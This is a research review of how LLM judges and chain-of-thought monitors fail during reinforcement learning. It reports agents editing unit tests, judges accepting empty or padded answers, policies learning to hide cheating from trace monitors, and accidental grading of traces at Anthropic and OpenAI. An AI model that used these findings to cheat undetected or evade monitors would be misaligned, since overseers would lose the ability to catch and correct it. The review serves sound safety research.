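The simplest defence was a prompt that told the judge to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots, and warned that the agent's thoughts might be misleading. With this prompt, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positives by 18 points instead of 27, and those of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3 instead of 7.5. The prompt barely helped Pixtral-12B, a small model from Mistral, whose false positives rose by 32 points instead of 36. A rubric method, in which the judge lists the task's key requirements and then checks them, also helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

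Giving the judges more compute had a limited effect. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of four reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false-positive rate from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative figures, because a rate that starts near 29% cannot rise by 93 percentage points, so the extra votes lowered the rate by only two or three points. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think for up to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced the rise from about 36% to 22%.

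Across the judges, strong warnings or removing the reasoning altogether cut flip rates by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but also reduced the judges' acceptance of real successes by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such defences make a judge stricter but no better at telling real progress from fake. In training, a defence that lowers the acceptance of faked and real successes by the same amount leaves the difference in reward between them unchanged.

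Removing the reasoning also deprives the judge of useful information, such as why the agent clicked something. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that the effect of showing a trace depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, 23.2% of them correctly, and judges assessed the answers with and without seeing the unedited traces.

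| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | With trace | Right answers rejected, without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted nearly every answer once it could read the reasoning. The two stronger judges caught more errors but rejected more right answers. The advantage of a strong judge may depend on which model wrote the trace. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, seeing the reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers.

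Tu and colleagues also edited traces to lower the score. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false ones strengthened the effect. Judges therefore respond to the facts in a trace, but an irrelevant digression can also count against the answer.

Telling a judge exactly what to check may work better than giving it a general warning. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) reversed the design of *Gaming the Judge* by changing the agent's actions, usually without changing its final reply. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated customer support desk and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Mohammadi then compared the judge's verdicts on the faulty and original versions of each run.

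The comparison is necessary because a judge can seem to detect faults just by rejecting a lot of runs. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also every correct one. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better when told to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But it flagged only 9 of the 50 runs where the fault was an invented promise in the reply, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence. The judge was much better at checking steps than claims, even though the support desk had a short written procedure to check against, which few web tasks have.

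### Persuasion, padding and empty answers

Similar weaknesses appear in mathematics, where the right answer is known. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions and found that all 14 judges tested often gave inflated scores. GPT-4o was the most robust, with increases of up to 4.2%. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) changed the structure of 4,687 solutions without changing their final answers. Of the five process reward models tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most vulnerable to added steps, with an inflation rate of 47.6%. Summing step scores already gives a model an incentive to pad its reasoning, and this weakness would add to it.

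The most extreme test removes the solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. The response contained only punctuation, a blank space or a stock phrase that would normally introduce a solution. They had noticed the flaw when a training run collapsed and the policy began writing little except such phrases, which the judge kept accepting. The table gives false positive rates for ten of these empty responses on five sets of questions.

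| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty openings added as wrong answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a larger judge was not always safer. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the larger model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better in mathematics, where it cut the larger model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero because the judge then had only the response and the reference to compare. On a set of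 general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Retraining was the most effective defence. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge still agreed closely with people on normal responses. But ordinary fine-tuning alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1% (see the last three Qwen2.5-7B rows), so the added examples mainly reduced the remaining worst cases.

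Newer judges are better in some respects. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's 2026 models on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a stock opening phrase on 3.2% of the problems but a single symbol on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the opening phrase on 1.5%, a one-word response on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns tested. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 study because the prompts differed. Still, a judge that rejects one kind of empty response may accept another on most problems. The nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* all date from 2024 or 2025, so its figures may not hold for current models either.

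### Whether a policy would find the flaw

Edited traces show that a judge can make errors that a policy could exploit, but whether the policy will exploit them in training also depends on how often it writes the text in question. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rate at which the policy writes a pattern by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. If the judge accepts a pattern 85% of the time but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 responses, the pattern is rewarded about once in 46 steps. A pattern that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but that appears in 4% of responses is rewarded about three times per step, so it is much more likely to spread.

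In the 12 main training runs where a policy began to exploit its judge, the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest product. In just six of those runs, it was also the flaw that the judge accepted most often. Lyu and colleagues first had to train the policy to write the patterns, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

Confident wording and premature claims of success are probably much more common in agents' reasoning than single-symbol answers, so a policy would have more opportunities to learn them. But *Gaming the Judge* did not measure how often agents invent progress without being asked to, and its rewrites came from a different model. We therefore can't predict from its results whether, or how quickly, the habit would spread in training.

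An edit test can also miss a flaw that a policy exploits during training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing solutions or making them wordier usually changed the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1, yet stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43% of the reward gains when policies trained against such models. This is possibly because researchers test a few kinds of edit, while a policy tries many variations and training reinforces those that score well. Because rewards are normalised, even a difference of less than 0.1 can determine which of several otherwise equal responses the policy learns from.

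## Experiments in which misbehaviour disappears from the trace

When a policy can edit its own tests and a judge deducts points for a written plan to do so, the policy should in theory earn the most by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in two stages. First, a monitor read the traces of a model in training without affecting its reward. Then, in separate runs, OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward.

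### From monitor to judge

The first stage used a frontier reasoning model in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Each task gave it a partly finished code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. (Unit tests are short programs that check whether code behaves as intended.) The model alternated between writing thoughts and viewing or editing files. It could pass by finishing the code or by subverting the tests, and when it subverted them, it often said so openly in its thoughts, with phrases such as "Let's hack". During the run, the model found two accidental loopholes that affected nearly every training environment. Each time, its cheating rate rose sharply until OpenAI's staff noticed and fixed the bugs.

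The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. OpenAI compared a version that was given only the model's actions, such as code changes and commands, with one that was also given the traces. The version with traces caught almost every hack that the other caught, and many that the other missed. OpenAI expects this gap to widen as models do more complex work. A bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find unless the trace describes it.

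In the second stage, OpenAI trained one agent on test results alone and another with the monitor's verdict included in its reward. The second agent received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing wrong, and 0 otherwise. Both agents could cheat very simply, by editing the test files despite instructions not to. The monitor now read only the trace, because OpenAI wanted to isolate the effect of training pressure on that text.

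The penalised agent cheated less than the baseline agent and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. The monitor could catch the baseline agent because that agent openly stated its plans.

An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI considers this a bad tradeoff. Suppose the baseline agent cheats on 60 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 54, leaving 6 undetected. The penalised agent cheats on 40 and the monitor catches 2, leaving 38 undetected. Cheating has fallen by a third, but undetected cheating has risen more than sixfold. A trainer who watched only the monitor would see detections fall from 54 to 2 and think the problem was almost solved.

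In one of OpenAI's examples, the baseline agent writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a certain function, and adds it. The penalised agent writes a longer trace about a counter that goes up when it should not. It finds a plausible cause and ends by proposing to fix the code, "or test adapted to behavior". That phrase is almost the only hint of the cheat that follows, in which the agent replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing. The diagnosis may have been real work that the agent gave up on, or text that survived training because the monitor scored it well. Either way, the agent did not need to hide its reasoning in a secret code, since deleting a check takes hardly any planning.

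OpenAI found that lighter pressure can make models both more capable and better behaved, but it still urges extreme caution because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. OpenAI also trained on outcomes alone and then used the monitor only to discard suspicious attempts. After a moderate amount of training, this seems to have produced more honest solutions than the penalty did, but not after a long run.

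The way OpenAI combined the two rewards also gave the agent little reason not to cheat on tasks it could hardly ever solve, because an honest failure and a detected cheat both earned 0. If honest work succeeds 2% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of cheats, honest work earns 0.02 on average and cheating earns 0.10. If a detected cheat earned −1 instead, cheating would average −0.80. An agent that had already learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning would still earn 1, but the harsher penalty might make an agent drop the exploit before it learned to hide it.

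### Replications and misleading scores

OpenAI ran its experiment on closed models and infrastructure. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports a 2026 replication on open models in two environments. One used short programming problems that the model could solve honestly. The other was a puzzle called Largest Island, set up so that only cheating could earn a reward. In both, models trained on a combined task and monitor reward learned to write harmless-looking traces while they continued to cheat. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, still detected most of the cheating.

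A penalty can also change how a model words the reasoning it needs for a task without changing how it does the task, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their prediction about conflicting rewards on two tasks, in which the model either inserted backdoors into code or tracked a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. A length penalty could create the conflict without any ban on bad thoughts. In the coin task, it pushed the model towards abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. Kaufmann and colleagues also found conflicting rewards much harder to optimise than the other kinds, which may be why some earlier attempts to produce obfuscation failed.

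The same penalty can also have very different effects in different runs. Zhou and Tao (2026, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*) trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The model could easily cheat by writing code that only returned the visible test's expected answer. A policy that cheats this way can settle on its answer almost at once, so they penalised early commitment. To detect it, they cut each trace short, had a frozen copy of the policy answer from that point, and checked whether its answer matched the full response's.

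Zhou and Tao trained with two versions of this penalty, three times each, changing only the random seed between runs of the same version. In all six runs the median score ended at zero, the lowest possible value. Yet in three runs at most 16% of responses passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, while in the other three at least 88% did. Without the penalty the figure was 98%. The policies that cheated had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which postponed the answer until after the cut. Zhou and Tao also considered an LLM judge that read the problem, the trace and the code. The judge did no better than chance at telling cheating responses from honest ones, so they did not train against it.

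Some penalties have worked better. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes training with two monitors that read internal activations instead of text. When the monitors' scores were part of the reward, cheating stayed low in all three runs with each monitor, and the monitors could still detect nearly all examples of cheating afterwards. Results were less reliable when a monitor's score was added directly to the training loss, which lets training adjust the activations the monitor reads. With one such penalty, cheating stayed low in only two of three runs, and the monitor flagged no cheating in any of them. Neither monitor was an LLM judge of traces, but the experiment is evidence that a policy does not always learn to evade a monitor it is trained against.

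### How a penalty on the output reaches the trace

An obvious response to OpenAI's result is to leave the trace alone and penalise only bad outputs. Drori, Marks and colleagues tested this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, and found that the trace can change anyway. Their explanation of this feedback spillover starts from the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters to raise the average reward. For a trace c followed by an output y, it is

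gradient = average of [ R(y) × ∇ log p(c) + R(y) × ∇ log p(y | c) ]

R(y) is the task reward minus the penalty, and it depends only on the output y. The model writes the trace c with probability p(c), then writes the output with probability p(y | c). ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the quantity after it fastest. The first term therefore makes traces followed by high-reward outputs more likely, and the second makes those outputs more likely once the trace is written.

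The penalty appears in the first term even though the judge never reads the trace. Suppose a policy always solves its task by copying a leaked answer, and half of its traces mention the leak. The output mentions the leak 80% of the time after those traces and 20% of the time after the others. The task reward is 1, and the judge deducts 1 when the output mentions the leak. Traces that mention the leak therefore receive an average reward of 0.2, while the others receive 0.8. Training makes traces that omit the leak more common because the outputs that follow them mention it less often. Drori and colleagues call this *conditional* feedback spillover.

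The second term adjusts only how the model writes outputs after a given trace. But the same parameters produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns not to mention a leak in its output may also stop mentioning it in its trace. This is *parametric* feedback spillover, and it can occur even if the trace doesn't influence the output.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. To prevent parametric spillover, a trainer can use one model to write the trace and another to write the output, an arrangement known as *mind and face*. The second term then changes only the output model. To prevent conditional spillover, a trainer can use *reward targeting*, which removes the penalty from the first term. With T for the task reward and P for the penalty, the gradient becomes

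gradient = average of [ T(y) × ∇ log p(c) + (T(y) − P(y)) × ∇ log p(y | c) ]

In the example, both kinds of trace now earn a reward of 1, so training no longer favours the silent ones. Neither remedy addresses both mechanisms, because using two separate models leaves the penalty in the first term, and reward targeting leaves the trace and the output with shared parameters.

### Three environments and two remedies

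Drori and colleagues tested spillover and the remedies in three environments and averaged the results over ten runs. They used the trace monitor only to measure the effect and never trained against it.

| Task | Policy | Penalty on the output | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer to a script that checks it | Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the script or, in other runs, reading it | Fewer mentions, though answers are nearly always right | Mentions return and reward stays high |
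| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | Writing out the full derivative | The full derivative disappears | Most of it returns, with the same reward |
| Answer a question that comes with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still uses the hint | Mentions return, but reward is close to zero |

The script task gives the clearest evidence of hidden behaviour. Drori and colleagues randomised the answer, so the policy could find it reliably only by reading the script. When the policy submitted the right answer without mentioning that it had read the script, its trace had left out a step it must have taken. Penalising the output produced this effect whether the penalty came from a simple word match or an LLM judge.

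In a preliminary version of the experiment, with a four-billion-parameter model, the LLM judge saw the policy's explanation of each command but not the command itself. Over 10,000 training attempts, the judge's average score for talk of reading the script in the traces fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the policy solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks than without the penalty. In one run of 40,000 attempts, the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. The initial loss in tasks solved may therefore shrink with more training, although one run is weak evidence. The policy often wrote that it could not read the script while reading it in the same turn.

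This setup strongly favours obfuscation. Honest work could not succeed, the cheat needed almost no reasoning, and the judge could not see the commands that would have exposed it. But the researchers did not have to search for the result. The first word penalties they tried worked, and they found a suitable prompt for the LLM judge after only a few attempts.

The polynomial task is weaker evidence. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which makes it unnecessary to write out the full derivative. The untrained model did not use this method, but the penalised one could have learned to. Drori and colleagues count the result as obfuscation because, they say, all three tasks require the penalised behaviour. But the product rule makes that behaviour unnecessary here, so the trace may accurately describe a new method, in which case a monitor has lost no information. Still, the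 change shows that a penalty on the output can influence how a model reasons.

In the hint task, the policy kept relying on the hint but mentioned it much less often in its traces. Drori and colleagues randomised the right answers here too, so the policy could not have worked them out itself. The remedies performed worst in this task. Each one alone kept the hint visible in the traces but lowered the training reward, and together they brought the reward close to zero. The remedies improved both monitorability and task performance in only two of the three environments, although the paper's abstract says the remedies improved both without noting this exception.

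Spillover can occur without misconduct. In a logic puzzle from the preliminary work, the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the output, and in some runs it disappeared from the trace too. A trace can therefore lose information about a topic simply because training discouraged mentioning it in the output. As in the other examples, the model could leave out the penalised text and still do the task. Drori and colleagues accept earlier findings that obfuscation does not seem to occur when the model needs the relevant text to succeed.

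### Hiding on tasks outside the training set

A further experiment on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B suggests that hiding can spread beyond the task where the model learned it. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The prompt included an instruction to ignore this information, but training rewarded the models for using it. An LLM judge penalised any mention of doing so, either in the trace or in a summary written after the trace.

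The researchers trained each model on three kinds of question and tested it on a fourth. With the trace penalty, the models used the leaks almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost no traces. In the clearest runs, the same happened on the new kind of question. With the summary penalty, the hiding also carried over to new tasks, even though no judge had read the traces in training. In one medical question, a user believed essential oils were the right treatment for a burn. The model's trace expressed false uncertainty about basic first aid, and the model then agreed with the user.

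The transfer was uneven. The published curves show the clearest examples from four runs, so they do not indicate how often transfer happens. When the researchers removed the tags that had marked the leaked information in training, hiding carried over for two of the four kinds of question but was absent or inconsistent for the other two. The models may have learned partly to avoid a topic and partly to respond to the format. The experiment still weakens the objection that obfuscation is specific to a single task.

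### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

The *KL penalty* can also affect a model's trace, though few trainers would think of it as a thinking reward. This common training term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and is meant to keep training stable and the text readable. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that it can lead a model to cheat without saying so in its trace.

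In one experiment, researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter open models, Olmo-3 and Qwen2.5, on programming problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. The prompt described loopholes in the environment and asked the models not to use them. Both models learned to use them anyway, with or without a KL penalty. Olmo's traces generally described the cheat when there was no penalty, but did so much less often with the penalty, in all three repeats. Qwen's traces often failed to match its behaviour even without the penalty, and adding it raised the mismatch rate to nearly 100%.

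On average, a KL penalty has the same effect as an extra reward for each token of

β × log(reference probability ÷ policy probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model rarely plans to cheat, so a trace that does so loses reward. Suppose the reference model would write a certain plan once in 1,000 responses, while the policy writes it in half of them. The logarithm is about −6.2, and with the researchers' β of 0.02 the plan costs about 0.12. If the code passes the tests with or without a written plan, the outcome reward gives the policy no reason to bear that cost. In these runs the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, so even a small term can matter when nothing opposes it.

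The researchers tried two remedies. Applying the KL penalty only to the final code cut the rate of unfaithful traces by about half. The remaining unfaithfulness may be parametric spillover, since the same parameters still produce both the trace and the code. The second remedy was a thinking reward, in which an LLM judge checked whether the trace matched the code and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a mismatch, while a successful hack added 4. The traces became faithful. However, the penalty applies to concealing a hack, not disclosing it, so a policy can cheat without incurring it if the trace discloses the cheating.

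This is a promising use of a trace judge, but the evidence is limited. The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The penalty also did not stop the cheating. On tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, the models that cheated openly did worse than the one that cheated silently. The researchers suggest that a model may absorb cheating more deeply when it reasons about it explicitly. If so, keeping the trace informative could make the model behave somewhat worse.

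### From small experiments to frontier training

Nearly all of these experiments used small or mid-sized models and cheats that the researchers had planted. Planted loopholes can be realistic, since OpenAI's frontier model found two loopholes in its ordinary training environments. It matters more that the planted cheats were simple, because a policy can carry out a simple cheat without a written plan. When the UK researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini without a trace in environments with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploit. This suggests that many current loopholes are simple enough for a model to exploit without revealing it in the trace, although known exploits are probably simpler than those that future models will discover.

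The judge in OpenAI's penalty experiment would have noticed the edited tests if it had been able to see the agent's actions. Anthropic found that monitoring both reasoning and outputs prevented current models from reasoning about malicious tasks undetected. But the added protection may not last if the judge's verdict becomes a reward, because training could remove the evidence from the trace, and the judge could then catch only what the actions reveal. The actions would still reveal an edited test file, but they might not reveal a subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code. No experiment described here settles how a policy would respond on such work to a judge that sees both the trace and the actions.

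Larger models can do more without writing it down, which could make the problem worse, but they are also more likely to solve a task honestly and never try the cheat. In a study of how well models can alter their traces on request, OpenAI found that larger models have more control, but that control declines with longer reasoning and further post-training. It concluded that this ability is unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at present. However, the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, which can gradually select traces that omit misbehaviour even if the model could not write them on request.

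The main null result at frontier scale comes from two of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI reports that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is good evidence that large amounts of outcome training do not automatically make traces uninformative. It is weaker evidence about penalties on traces, which those runs were not designed to test. An average over many evaluations could also hide a loss on one topic, and feedback spillover should mostly affect topics that training penalises in the output. OpenAI's models did have very low monitorability on one test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Spillover could be the cause, since developers often train against sycophancy, but the evaluation does not show whether it is.

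The experiments also differ from production runs in the amount of pressure, because they apply one penalty to a narrow set of tasks until the policy adapts. A production run covers many tasks and may expose only a few traces to a judge, sometimes by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. If cheating is rare, the policy may never cheat often enough to learn to do it without mentioning it in the trace. Brief or diluted pressure should therefore do less damage, but the experiments do not show how much is safe.

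Some people think developers should train against monitors more. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that all alignment training already relies on imperfect proxies for good behaviour, and that sufficiently strong and varied monitors may be safe to train against. It accepts that such training also favours misbehaviour the monitors miss, and recommends keeping some monitors for evaluation only. OpenAI's result is compatible with part of this argument, because its penalty did reduce cheating, but it is hard to know how much of the apparent improvement is real.

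In these experiments, researchers could tell whether cheating had stopped or had only disappeared from the trace, because they had another way to detect it. Zhou and Tao ran hidden tests, and Drori and colleagues randomised the answers so that a correct one showed the policy had cheated. A monitor reserved for evaluation is a weaker check if it also relies on the trace, since text that deceives the training judge may deceive the monitor too. Developers are most tempted to penalise traces when they cannot recognise misconduct from the model's actions, which is also when they are least likely to notice that the model has learned to hide it.

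## Production training runs in which graders saw the traces

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed training released models with graders that could read the reasoning traces. A grader here is any program or model that scores a response, such as an LLM judge. Most of these exposures were mistakes, but they are relevant because the experiments don't settle how much training pressure can be put on a trace before it becomes less informative.

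### Anthropic's three exposures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports the largest exposure. It assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026. A technical error let the reward code see the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode, or trajectory, is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes came from three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

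The 8% includes every episode in which the reward code received the trace, whether or not the trace changed the reward. A program that only compares a number with an answer key, for example, ignores the trace. But in some episodes the trace went to a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response and can react to anything in the text. Anthropic did not publish the number of such episodes.

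Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long traces, the share in which the model succeeded unnoticed rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error alone probably does not explain the rise, since it also affected the training of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is also much more capable, and Anthropic has no version of it trained without the error for comparison.

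In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. Its traces therefore did not carry a hidden code that it needed for the mathematics. Paraphrasing doesn't reveal what the model left out, though, and omission is the more likely result of a grader that penalizes certain statements. If a topic is missing from the trace, Anthropic expects that the model is not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it, but the topic may still influence what the model does.

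Redwood Research identifies two other incidents. An earlier technical error exposed the traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training on them, so no software check would have prevented it.

### How hard the errors were to find

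Redwood Research argues that someone could have caught the 8% error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the reader would have had to know that a visible trace was a fault, and not knowing this may have been part of the problem. For the smaller error in Opus 4.6, the same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an affected example.

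A second check doesn't require anyone to read the traces. A developer can take finished episodes, change only the trace, and see whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. *Gaming the Judge* used this method on web agents, and a developer can apply it to the training system itself. It would also separate the harmless exposures, where the code ignored the trace, from those that put pressure on the trace. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

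Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic's procedures. It argues that a company that can't reliably carry out its training plan can't fully trust its safety evaluations either, and it expects such errors to multiply as AI systems do more of the development work. Anthropic partly agrees. It judges that the errors pose no significant risk at this model's level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety argument relies only slightly on readable traces, so Anthropic had less reason to protect them than a developer that depends on them.

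### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI does depend on them, and in the same post Redwood Research applauded the company for apparently having kept its graders away from traces. But OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen traces, scanned its past training runs, and found that LLM graders had read traces in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings, and Redwood published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the grader that saw traces scored 1.5% of trajectories.

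OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for two reasons. First, access to the trace barely changed the grader's scores. A grader with access agreed with one without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

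Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence, because it rules out a large and easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility. If the grader had given no reward to any response whose trace admitted to cheating, as the monitor did in OpenAI's 2025 penalty experiment, its scores would have visibly depended on the trace wherever cheating was common.

However, neither test is sensitive to small effects. Suppose two graders that can't see the trace, given slightly different prompts, disagree on 3% of responses. An extra 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the trace would be hard to distinguish from that background disagreement.

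The monitorability score has a similar limit, because a behaviour that a model shows once in 1,000 responses would almost never meet its published thresholds. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes tests that add something to a prompt, such as a hint, and compare 30 responses with the addition to 30 without it. To decide whether the addition had an effect worth measuring, the current version compares 18 responses of each kind and requires a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. A behaviour that never occurs without the hint must therefore occur in at least four of the 18 responses with it. Other tests need at least three examples of the behaviour before OpenAI reports a result.

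The strict rule is well justified, because the earlier one, which kept any problem with an apparent effect, gave a misleading result. Under it, monitorability on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to fall late in a frontier training run. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the score reflected chance errors. But under the strict rule, a flat score is informative only about behaviour that is common in the tests.

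### A rare remark that disappears

Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case that both tests could miss. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its trace that it has power-seeking goals its developers did not intend. The grader lowers the reward for those trajectories and grades the others normally. The model learns to stop mentioning the goals. Its traces are otherwise unchanged, so the monitorability score stays flat, and the grader's average scores hardly change.

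The affected share of all training is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if the model mentioned its goals in 1% of the affected trajectories.) The absolute amount depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI does not publish. Redwood guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, the grader saw 150 billion tokens, and the penalised trajectories contain 150 million. At DeepSeek-R1's average of about 8,800 thinking tokens per contest problem, that would be roughly 17,000 traces. For comparison, Drori, Marks and colleagues needed only 10,000 training attempts to make a small model talk much less about the script it was reading.

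The comparison is rough, partly because agents' trajectories are often far longer than contest solutions, which would reduce the number of traces. The small model also practised one task repeatedly, whereas the penalised traces in Redwood's scenario are scattered among a vast number of unrelated traces. Still, the calculation shows why the review treats the scale of training as the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. Even a tiny fraction of a frontier run may involve more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than almost any published study of how quickly traces lose information.

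Redwood's estimate assumes that training changes the traces in proportion to how much of the variation in reward comes from the grader seeing them. If seeing the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation as everything else combined, then training on N trajectories should change the traces about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories whose reward depends only on the trace. Redwood says that simple policy gradients with small updates would scale this way, and that it knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, although frontier developers probably know more.

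Normalisation could make the effect larger than this estimate implies. Suppose a trainer samples 16 responses to a question, as DeepSeek did, and 15 receive the same reward while one receives slightly less because its trace contains an alarming remark. After normalisation, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 however small the deduction was. If OpenAI normalises rewards in a similar way, a grader could strongly discourage a rare remark while barely changing the average reward. The effect would be weaker if outcome rewards differed between the responses or scores varied for other reasons.

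OpenAI has experimental evidence to the contrary. It trained models with various amounts of pressure on their traces and found no change in the properties it checked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to the pressure than the training of any affected released model did. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But training can change different properties at different speeds, and a model might stop making occasional remarks about its goals much sooner than it changes its tone. The model also doesn't need such remarks for its task, so training should remove them easily. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with such properties.

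The scenario also requires the model to have such goals and write about them, and there is no public sign that GPT-5.4 Thinking did. If it had mentioned them in 0.1% of trajectories, OpenAI's staff or its automated monitors might well have noticed. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the scenario unlikely but could not share the reasons.

### Redwood's verdict and what it depends on

Redwood Research subjectively estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra risk Redwood would otherwise have attached to deploying the affected models. It also judges that there is perhaps a 3% chance that letting graders see their traces taught the models to suppress remarks about power-seeking goals or other concerning statements.

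Such suppression, if it happened, probably did not make the models much more dangerous to use, because a model would still have to reason about a complicated harmful plan to carry it out, and a monitor could still read that reasoning. But developers would know less about their models. They might miss a sign of bad goals that a model would otherwise have revealed unprompted, fail to recognise subtle misconduct as intentional, and pass the problem on to later models.

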